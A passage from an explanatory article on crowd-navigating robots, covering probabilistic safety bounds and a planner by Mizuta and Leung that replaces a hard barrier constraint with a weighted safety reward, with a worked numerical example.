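The designer chooses δ, the target rate of prediction failures. The term r shrinks as the robot gains experience, but very slowly. If the constant that controls it is 1, r is 0.23 after 1,000 steps and still 0.11 after a million. These are worst-case figures, so the robot may do much better. But the bound is weakest when the crowd is dense, because the robot then loses track of people and runs out of certified actions more often. The bound also allows violations to cluster. A robot that is too close to people on 1% of its steps might take all of those steps in one crowded doorway.

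### When the barrier becomes a reward

A barrier condition can also become a term in a reward, and then it no longer forbids anything. Mizuta and Leung (2025), in *Unified Generation-Refinement Planning*, start with a hard minimum distance from every person in their statement of the problem. Their planner replaces it with a safety reward:

w × min(0, rate of change of h + α(h))

As before, the safety margin h is the squared distance minus the square of the minimum distance, and α(h) sets how fast h may shrink. The reward is zero when the barrier condition holds and negative when it doesn't. Suppose the minimum distance is 0.5 m, and a robot 1 m from a person drives straight at them at 1 m/s. Then h is 0.75 and falls at 2 per second. With α(h) = h, it may fall at no more than 0.75 per second, so the robot breaks the condition by 1.25. The penalty is 0.125 with a weight of 0.1 and 1.125 with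 a weight of 0.9.

Mizuta and Leung use five weights, from 0.1 to 0.9, instead of picking one. For each weight, a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians generates 40 candidate motions, so the 200 candidates range from pushy to cautious. The planner takes the best few, improves each one separately and executes the one with the lowest cost. It keeps them separate because the average of a path to the left of somebody and a path to the right might run straight into that person. In a simulated crowd, this approach roughly halved the collision rate compared with combining all the candidates.

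The final choice depends on a cost that combines progress towards the goal with a penalty for being close to people. A candidate that breaks the barrier condition can therefore still be chosen if it makes enough progress. In tests where the robot's measurements were noisy, a version with a different kind of generator sometimes collided slightly less, but it finished further from its goal because it slowed down or took longer routes.

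A reward of this kind helps find good candidates quickly, and the planner generates its motions in under a tenth of a second. But the reward provides none of the barrier's guarantee, even if the world behaves exactly as the model predicts. To restore the guarantee, the designer has to check the chosen motion against the original condition before the robot executes it.
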